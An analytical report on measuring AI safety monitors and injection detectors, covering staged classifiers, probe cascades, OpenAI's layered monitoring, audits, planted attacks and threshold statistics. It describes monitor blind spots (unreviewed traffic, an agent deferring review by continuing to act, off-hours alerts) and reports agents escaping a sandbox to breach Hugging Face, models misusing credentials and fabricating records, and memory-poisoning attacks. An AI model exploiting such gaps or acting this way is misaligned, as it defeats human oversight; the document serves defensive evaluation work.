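Anthropic's action classifier for Claude Code reviews actions in stages. Fixed rules first allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without model review. For most other actions, a model gives a one-token answer, yes or no, on whether to block, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it answers yes, the model reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. The two model passes differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all of the stored computation from the first.

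| | FPR on 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Miss rate on 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Dividing the rates in the second row by those in the first gives the second stage's own performance. The second stage keeps about 5% of the false flags and 96% of the true flags on the synthetic attempts, but only 89% of the true flags on the real overeager actions. It therefore causes more than half of the misses on real actions, although with 52 actions that is five or six cases.

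In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm.

The second stage still seems clearly worthwhile. A session with 200 benign actions would have an average of 17 false blocks at an FPR of 8.5%, but less than one at 0.4%. If the errors were independent, about a quarter of such sessions at the higher rate would reach the limit of 20 blocks, at which the system escalates to a person.

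The trade also looks good financially. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a single dangerous action, so that one action in 200,000 is dangerous. The second stage then removes about 156,000 false blocks for each real overeager action it wrongly lets through. At the invented price of $1.60 per block, those false blocks would cost about $250,000.

Sessions with 200 classified actions may be unusually long. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a block. If all those blocks were false alarms and the FPR were still 0.4%, Gusto's sessions would average about 26 classified actions.

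### Calling the second model only when the first is unsure

A staged review doesn't have to check every flag. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a cascade that Google DeepMind tested on requests for help with cyberattacks. Here an "attack" is a user's prompt, and the study doesn't cover agent sessions. A probe reads the activations that Gemini produces anyway, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running an LLM classifier. The cascade has two thresholds:

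- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt without further review.
- If the score is in between, an LLM decides.

The cascade had a lower error score than either the probe or the LLM alone when the LLM decided about 8% of cases. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the cost. Calling Flash on 8% of prompts would normally cost about 1/12 as much as calling it on all of them, so the 1/50 figure presumably comes from calling Flash less often or on shorter prompts than average.

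The cascade can beat both of its parts because they make different mistakes. The probe flagged 6.7% of short, innocent questions about cybersecurity, compared with 14.1% for Flash, and it missed fewer known jailbreaks. But it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 20.7% for Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the LLM made the results worse. However, most of the error bars overlap, so the cascade's lead over Flash is uncertain.

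The error score, which Kramár and colleagues call the test loss, is a weighted average of error rates on nine sets of prompts. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on innocent prompts that resemble attacks. So when one set of ordinary traffic is compared with one set of attacks, one point of FPR counts as much as ten points of recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, this would value a catch at about 100 false alarms. At that value, switching from Monitor A to Monitor B makes almost no difference.

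The published test losses don't seem to use the stated weights. They match the published error rates only if misses have a weight of 2, which treats missed attacks even more leniently. With a weight of 5, the loss would be about 3.1% instead of 2.0% for Flash alone, and about 4.2% instead of 2.6% for the probe alone. The cascade's lead over Flash might also change. An operator who cares more about misses should redo the comparison with their own weights before copying the design.

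### OpenAI's layers and its limits on paging

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then a human response. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. The reviewer then reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the investigative agent can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. For sensitive work, the automated investigation then compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

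OpenAI's later layers receive more evidence than the earlier ones, whereas Anthropic's two stages read the same input. The extra evidence should help dismiss false alarms about actions that look suspicious only out of context. It may also help confirm real attacks, since network logs can show a connection that the agent never mentioned.

According to NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the model reviewer. That makes sense where a miss would do great harm, and our organisation might send every session to its second model for the same reason.

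This arrangement costs much less than having a second large model read everything, which Kramár and colleagues say could double the cost of running the monitored model. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring added 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Even after all these layers, false alarms limit when OpenAI can wake people up. Diario TI reports three levels of paging:

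| Traffic | When an alert can page someone |
|---|---|
| Frontier training | At any hour |
| Other monitored traffic | Working hours only |
| Internal Codex use | Never |

Our invented organisation would have the same problem. Its staged system produces about 285 flags a week, or around 14 in each eight-hour night, and about ten of those 14 are false. Nobody would answer those pages for long, even though paging looks well worth the money at $90 for a false page and $4,500 for an attack stopped in time. The $90 figure also depends on the person being able to recover by the next day. A third stage that kept 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones would cut the false alarms to about ten a week, including about one every other night, but would lose about nine catches a week.

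Restricting pages to working hours also reduces the value of a catch. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of all hours, so if agents run around the clock, most alerts will arrive when nobody is on duty. An alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours until someone arrived at nine on Monday. An automatic pause can help, since it loses some computing time but doesn't wake anyone. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts can already pause the workload, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

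When OpenAI monitors outside customers, the system can pause the conversation and let the user review what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The system does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff, so customers have to deal with false alarms themselves.

Traffic that never reaches the first stage also lowers recall. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. An agent could also postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to act, because the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user. If 10% of our organisation's sessions never reached the first stage, and attacks were as common in them as elsewhere,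 overall recall would fall from 85.5% to 77%. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these problems, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

### What a random audit can show

OpenAI also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still finding out whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. A random sample suits this purpose because it doesn't depend on what anyone expects an attack to look like.

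A random audit is much less useful for measuring recall when attacks are rare. In our example, the first stage leaves 94,915 sessions unflagged, ten of which contain an attack. Auditing 5% of them would take about 4,750 reviews a week and find one missed attack every two weeks on average, with six weeks out of ten turning up none.

The next table gives typical results, assuming the reviewer recognises every attack it reads. The last column shows the range of first-stage recall consistent with each result at roughly 95% confidence.

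| Length of audit | Sessions reviewed | Missed attacks found | First-stage recall could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4,746 | 0 | 60% to 100% |
| 13 weeks | about 62,000 | 7 | 80% to 95% |
| One year | about 247,000 | 26 | 86% to 93% |

A year of audits gives a fairly good estimate, but the agents, the attacks and probably the monitor will have changed by then. If attacks were ten times rarer, even a year of audits would find only two or three.

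The audit is better at detecting a large failure. If a new kind of attack got past the first stage 200 times a week, the sample would contain about ten cases in the first week. The organisation would notice within days if the reviewer could recognise the attack, but running the audit for longer would not reveal an attack that both stages miss.

The reviewer's own false alarms can outnumber its real finds, as they can when estimating the base rate. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the sampled sessions, it will report nearly ten false finds for each real one, so someone has to check every session it flags.

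The audit also leaves out the attacks that the second stage dismisses. In our example, the second stage dismisses about 4,800 flags a week, including four or five attacks, so attacks are about nine times as common among the dismissed flags as among the unflagged sessions. An organisation that wants to find missed attacks should therefore spend some of its audit budget on dismissed flags. A person or a different model should review them, because the second stage has already misjudged the attacks among them.

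### Replayed incidents and planted attacks

Rather than wait a long time for rare attacks, an operator can supply them, for example by replaying a recorded incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the agents' recorded behaviour. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

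A replay of the incident measures how quickly the alert comes, which a random audit may not reveal for a fast attack. But detecting one incident is weak evidence of high recall, because a system that caught only half of such incidents would still have an even chance of catching this one. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the current system should be unusually good at detecting it. The misalignment monitors weren't running during the evaluations in which the incident began. If such evaluations fall under working-hours paging, as Diario TI's account suggests, the 30-hour margin could disappear over a weekend.

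OpenAI also had a live case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence that the alert reaches someone in time, but it is only one case, and it occurred in traffic for which OpenAI allows paging at any hour.

Planted attacks can provide the sample size that audits and replays lack. With 200 planted attacks and a true recall of 85.5%, the estimated recall would usually be within five percentage points of the true value. The attacks need to enter before the first stage, because giving them directly to the second reviewer would test only that stage. Planted attacks measure only recall, so the FPR still has to be measured on ordinary traffic.

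The main weakness of planted attacks is that real ones may be different. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, which suggests a real improvement. But Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, and the test doesn't show whether the new version also blocks more ordinary work.

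Agents can produce more varied test cases than a fixed list can. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The company can also use these cases to check whether its safeguards detect the behaviour. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records for lost data. Finding enough such cases in ordinary traffic might take years, but the auditors' success rate is weak evidence of how often models misbehave this way without them.

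OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts for its monitoring system, but Diario TI notes that the company published no detection rates. OpenAI reported only that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other models in the same family, and acknowledged that part of this lead came from a prompt optimised for Sol. Without the recall and false positive rate of each layer, an outsider can't work out how many attacks the probes miss or how many real alerts the later layers dismiss.

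## Testing whether the measured trade will hold in use

A monitor's published recall and FPR come from one test, and either rate can change on an organisation's own traffic. Small changes in the FPR matter a lot. If Monitor B had an FPR of 4% in use instead of 2%, switching from A would add about 3,000 false alarms a week instead of 999, or 300 for each extra catch instead of 100. A buyer can look beforehand for signs of most of the problems that make a test misleading.

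### Benign cases that don't resemble ordinary work

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studies an attack in which someone plants a rule in an agent's long-term memory, such as one to send certain reports to an outside address. The agent must read the rule from memory before following it in a later session, so Leong trained a classifier on the order of the agent's tool calls. The classifier in effect flags any session in which the agent reads its memory and then sends an email, and its recall is 98%.

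Leong first measured the FPR on sessions in which a defence, or the agent's own refusal, had stopped a planted attack. Nothing harmful happened in those sessions, but they weren't ordinary work. Leong then ran 13 language models through 4,160 sessions with no attack. In each, the agent had to look up something like a deadline and email its team. The classifier flagged 41.2% of these sessions. At that rate, our invented organisation would get about 41,000 false alarms a week, and about one flag in 420 would be for an attack.

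The FPR also varied between models, from 0% for several that don't tend to check their memory before acting to 76–100% for three that do. A model's behavior can also change with its tools. GPT-4.1 never triggered the classifier when it had to look up facts by their exact names, but with a search tool it consulted its memory before emailing in 33 of 40 benign sessions. An operator therefore needs the FPR for the models and tools it runs.

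An obvious fix is to flag only emails to outside recipients. This seemed to work perfectly only because every benign session in the test emailed a colleague. Leong then set 200 benign tasks that required writing to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents sent 129 of these emails, and the combined rule (a memory read followed by an outside email) flagged 58 of them (45%).

You can spot this problem by checking where the benign cases came from. Failed attacks, or tasks that all follow one pattern, are a poor substitute for a random sample of last month's sessions.

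### Harmless cases that look like attacks

Even a random sample may contain few of the cases that cause most false alarms. A hard benign set is a collection of harmless cases that resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built one with 1,472 prompts. They wrote 600 and took the other 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, selecting prompts that mention topics such as security or system prompts. The next table compares how three detectors they trained performed on those 872 prompts and on an ordinary test set.

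| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | FPR on ordinary benign prompts | FPR on 872 hard benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, a larger one | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% |

A buyer who saw only the F1 scores would have no reason to expect the rates in the last column. Shire and Kim point out that these rates come from a stress test and aren't estimates of the FPR in use. An operator can get a rough estimate by weighting the two rates by each kind of case's share of benign traffic. If one benign case in 20 resembles the hard ones, DeBERTa's overall FPR is 0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 31.4%, or about 2.7%, and more than half of the false alarms come from the cases that resemble the hard ones. A company whose staff write about security all day would have a much higher FPR.

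A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa confidently misclassified 32% of the hard benign prompts, giving them scores of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold in all five training runs and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or more and the FPR on the 872 prompts at 10% or less. DeBERTa's lowest FPR with that F1 averaged 22.6%.

Adding hard benign examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the 600 prompts that Shire and Kim wrote, but many remained on the 872 from public sources. A vendor who fixes the false alarms a customer reports, then retests on similar examples, may therefore see an improvement that doesn't extend to other traffic. The customer should keep some hard cases for its own tests and never send them to the vendor.

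### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Liu's re-evaluation of injection detectors, cited earlier for its count of blocked tasks, also measured recall on three benchmarks. The AgentDojo test had 432 tool outputs with a planted instruction and 585 without one. The τ-bench test, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, had 584 outputs with injections and 1,533 without. The BIPIA test, which hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code, had 2,435 cases with injections and 1,200 without. The first three columns of results use each detector's default threshold, and the AgentDojo FPR comes from the separate set of 339 attack-free outputs.

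| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Benign τ-bench tasks flagged at least once | Recall at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | Recall at 1% FPR, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
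| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Recall and FPR must be measured at the same threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches roughly 74% of the injections in AgentDojo but flags 20% of the benign outputs. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, it catches 2.1% of the injections. A vendor could accurately report a recall of 74% and an FPR of 1% from different thresholds, but no single threshold achieves both.

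Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs that he used in the test, which he notes favours the detectors. A 1% budget allows five false alarms on 585 benign outputs, so each threshold is just high enough to flag only five. The measured FPR therefore can't exceed 1%, but on new outputs from the same source, the same threshold could easily have an FPR anywhere between 0.4% and 2%. An operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the new outputs, so they must either risk going over budget or set a stricter threshold and catch fewer attacks.

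The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of benign cases, then measure the FPR on another set without changing the threshold. A report that gives an FPR of exactly 1.0% has probably skipped this step, since a threshold fixed in advance usually misses its target FPR slightly. Tied scores can also cause a miss.

A threshold is also reliable only for the trained version of the detector it was chosen on. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 on separate validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance was similar in all five runs because F1 barely changes over a wide range of thresholds, but an operator who kept the old threshold after retraining could get a very different number of flags. Operators should reset the threshold after every update.

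### Rankings that change with the material

In Liu's table, PIGuard has by far the highest recall on BIPIA and nearly the lowest on AgentDojo. Prismor does well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, while Sheltron does the opposite. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For recall at an FPR of 1%, Kendall's τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks.

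False alarms were more predictable. Liu found that rankings by FPR on AgentDojo and τ-bench agreed fairly well (0.67), but false alarms on ordinary prose were a poor guide to those on either benchmark. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% and 67% of tool outputs in the two benchmarks.

Training data seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These contained none of the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test, but they had the same kinds of emails and tables around the attacks. The training set also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so familiarity with an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. A buyer should therefore ask what kinds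 of input a detector was trained on, as well as whether its training data included any of the test cases.

Akinrele and Gowda found the same instability across three test sets, the first of which was described earlier. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over three training splits.

| Detector | Harmful requests among ordinary instructions | Injections among harmless lookalikes | Standard injection benchmark |
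|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 11.1% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| RoBERTa | 43.6% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | 33.7% | 35.2% | 9.8% |

RoBERTa was the best of the three on the first set and the worst on the second. LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner that uses the ProtectAI v2 model, caught 33% of attacks on the standard benchmark at an FPR of 5%, but only one of 339 when the benign prompts were lookalikes. Results also varied between training splits. DeBERTa's recall among the lookalikes at an FPR of 5% averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so a single training run would have been almost useless for estimating it.

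Averages over several subjects can hide similar differences. In Shire and Kim's tests on specialised material, DistilBERT caught more than 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 43.5% of those about code. Its FPR was 25% on legal text and below 3% on the other three subjects, although the legal figure varied a lot between training runs.

The safest test therefore uses the operator's own material. The operator can easily copy Liu's method of replaying known tool calls, then replay them with planted attacks to produce the injected cases. The detector should receive its input exactly as it would in use. Sheltron, for example, accepts a label for the source of each text, and labelling τ-bench's outputs as "other" instead of tool results raised Sheltron's false positive rate from 4.4% to 85.6%.

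### How many cases a test needs

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR above zero. If the test has n benign cases, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 3 ÷ n, the same limit used earlier for missed attacks. If the cases are independent and the true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

| Benign cases with no false alarm | The FPR could still be |
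|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, so its FPR there could still have been as high as 0.9%. On τ-bench, its FPR was 0.7%. Akinrele and Gowda fixed their thresholds on validation sets that contained 41 benign prompts, and a threshold that flagged none of them could still have an FPR of 7%.

Benign cases are at least easy to collect, since nearly every ordinary session is benign. Our organisation could run a monitor on 3,000 past sessions and read only those it flags.

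The cases have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task mostly aren't. In one of Leong's tests, an open-weight model read its memory before emailing in 60 of 60 benign runs. If all 60 runs are independent, the 95% interval for the rate is 94–100%. But the runs used only two distinct set-ups, and a sample size of two gives an interval of 34–100%. A report that gives thousands of runs but doesn't say how many different tasks they cover may contain much less evidence than it appears to.

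Attacks are harder to collect, so recall is usually the less certain of the two rates. The 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √[recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of attacks]

Monitor A's recall of 70%, measured on 100 attacks, has a margin of error of 9 points, so its true recall could be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 attacks.

### Comparing two monitors on the same attacks

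Monitor B's recall of 80%, also measured on 100 attacks, could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. This range overlaps with A's, but it doesn't follow that the test can't tell them apart. If both monitors processed the same attacks, we can compare them attack by attack:

| | B catches it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A catches it** | 65 | 5 |
| **A misses it** | 15 | 15 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 attacks on which the monitors disagree. If the monitors were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, under that assumption, and it is about 0.04. If we ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 100 attacks, it would be about 0.10.

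The number of disagreements matters as well as the difference. If B had gained 30 attacks and lost 20, its recall would still be ten points higher, but p would be about 0.20. A buyer should therefore ask how many attacks were gained and how many were lost, especially as the lost attacks may be the more harmful ones.

A low p-value is evidence that B catches more attacks, but to decide whether the change is worthwhile, we also need to know how uncertain the trade ratio is. The 95% interval for the gain in recall runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points. Suppose the organisation also runs both monitors on 10,000 benign sessions, and B flags 140 that A passes while A flags 40 that B passes. The FPR then rises by one point, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.26.

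The best estimate of the trade ratio is still 10. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a ratio, gives a range from about 1.4 to 20. At a base rate of 0.1%, each extra catch could come with 50 to 690 extra false alarms. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the attacks, so testing more benign sessions would hardly narrow the range.

If a catch is worth $4,500 and a false alarm costs $20, B breaks even at 225 extra false alarms per extra catch, which is well inside the range. If the organisation has to choose today, it should pick B, because the best estimate favours it. If it can wait, a test on about 250 attacks with the same pattern of gains and losses would bring the whole range below 225.

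Comparing the monitors at the same number of flags, where A catches 78% of attacks and B catches 80%, requires a much larger test. If, out of 100 attacks, B catches six that A misses and misses four that A catches, p is about 0.75. It would take almost 1,000 attacks with the same pattern to show that B is better. An organisation without that many attacks can't tell which monitor ranks sessions better, so it makes sense to keep the one that costs less to run.

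### Wrong labels

Shire and Kim checked the labels of 200 hard benign prompts. One annotator judged that three weren't clearly benign, and a second, who didn't know the first one's answers, agreed on all but one prompt. Shire and Kim treat that single disagreement as an error rate of 0.5%, but the three reclassified prompts suggest a rate of about 1.5% (95% interval 0.5% to 4.3%).

An error of this size hardly matters when the FPR is 31%, but it matters a lot for a monitor like A. If labellers had missed attacks in 1.5% of the test's "benign" sessions and A caught 70% of those, its measured FPR would be about 2% instead of 1%, because the attacks it caught would be counted as false alarms.

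Someone should therefore read the flagged benign cases before counting them as false alarms. To compare two monitors, that person should read the cases flagged by either one, without knowing which monitor flagged them. If only one monitor's flags are reviewed, only that monitor's errors will be corrected.

The definition of a successful attack can cause larger errors. Leong at first counted an attack as successful if the attacker's address appeared anywhere in the agent's email, including the text. Counting only the recipient field cut the success rate against GPT-5.1 from 98.3% to 62.5% of 120 runs. The pattern that the classifier looks for appeared in 99.2% of the runs under both definitions, so the share of runs with the pattern that were successful attacks fell from about 99% to at most 63%. An operator may well want to flag failed attacks too, but should decide that before the test.

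A broken test can also produce a misleadingly low FPR. In one of Leong's benign tests, the agent looked up a contact in its memory under a slightly different name from the one stored there. Every lookup failed and the agent sent no emails, so a detector that looks for an email after a lookup had nothing to flag. After Leong corrected the name, all 100 sessions showed the pattern. Readers can easily notice this kind of failure if the report includes the number of benign tasks the agents completed.

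### Traffic that changes after the test

Even a sound test goes out of date when the agents, their tools or their tasks change. Leong trained the classifier on sessions in which the agent's memory tool was called "recall_fact". When the agent used a tool called "memory_search" instead, the classifier caught none of 38 successful attacks by GPT-4.1. It caught 33 of them once Leong set it to treat the two names as the same.

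This kind of failure is dangerous because it looks like an improvement. If a software update renames a tool, flags drop and reviewers are relieved, even though attacks are getting through. A weekly count of flags would reveal the drop, and running a fixed set of planted attacks each week would show whether recall had also fallen.

The FPR can change just as suddenly. Leong collected one set of benign document-sharing sessions on two dates, and the same classifier's FPR differed by a factor of about 44. The agents also completed the tasks at very different rates. Leong couldn't establish why, because neither set of records included the exact version of the model in use. Operators should record the versions of the agent's model, its tools and the monitor with every session, and measure the detection rate and FPR again when any of them changes.

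Liu points out that recall can also be lower against attackers who adapt to the monitor than on a fixed set of attacks, while the false alarms remain.

### What a report on a new monitor should state

Liu advises operators to measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, calculate how many tasks those alarms would block, report recall at a fixed low FPR, and check the detector's training data. The checklist below covers these points and others, with invented answers for Monitor B. If a vendor can answer only a few of the questions, the most important are probably where the benign cases came from and how the threshold was set, because mistakes there can change the FPR by a large factor.

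| What to state | Example for Monitor B |
|---|---|
| What counts as an attack | A planted instruction or harmful act, including failed attempts |
| What counts as one case, and its usual length | A whole session of about 50 steps |
| Number, source and variety of attacks | 100 attacks of 20 kinds, none of them in the training data |
| Number and source of benign cases | 10,000 random sessions from last month, plus 500 hard benign ones reported separately |
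| Who checked the labels, and how often they disagreed | Two reviewers, who disagreed on 1% of the cases they both read |
| How and when the developers set the threshold | On 10,000 other sessions, before the test |
| Recall and FPR reached, with 95% intervals | 80% (72–88%) and 2.0% (1.7–2.3%) |
| Attacks gained and lost against the current monitor | 15 gained and 5 lost |
| Recall of the current monitor at the same number of flags | 78% |
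| Extra false alarms per extra catch at the expected base rate | 100 (50–690) at a base rate of 0.1% |
| What happens after a flag, and how many benign tasks it disrupts | The system blocks the action; 5% of the tasks with a false alarm fail |
| How soon the flag comes | Before the harmful action in 70 of the 80 catches |
| Running cost and delay | Nine cents and two seconds per session |
| Versions tested, and when to test again | Named versions of the agent, tools and monitor; after any update, or every three months |
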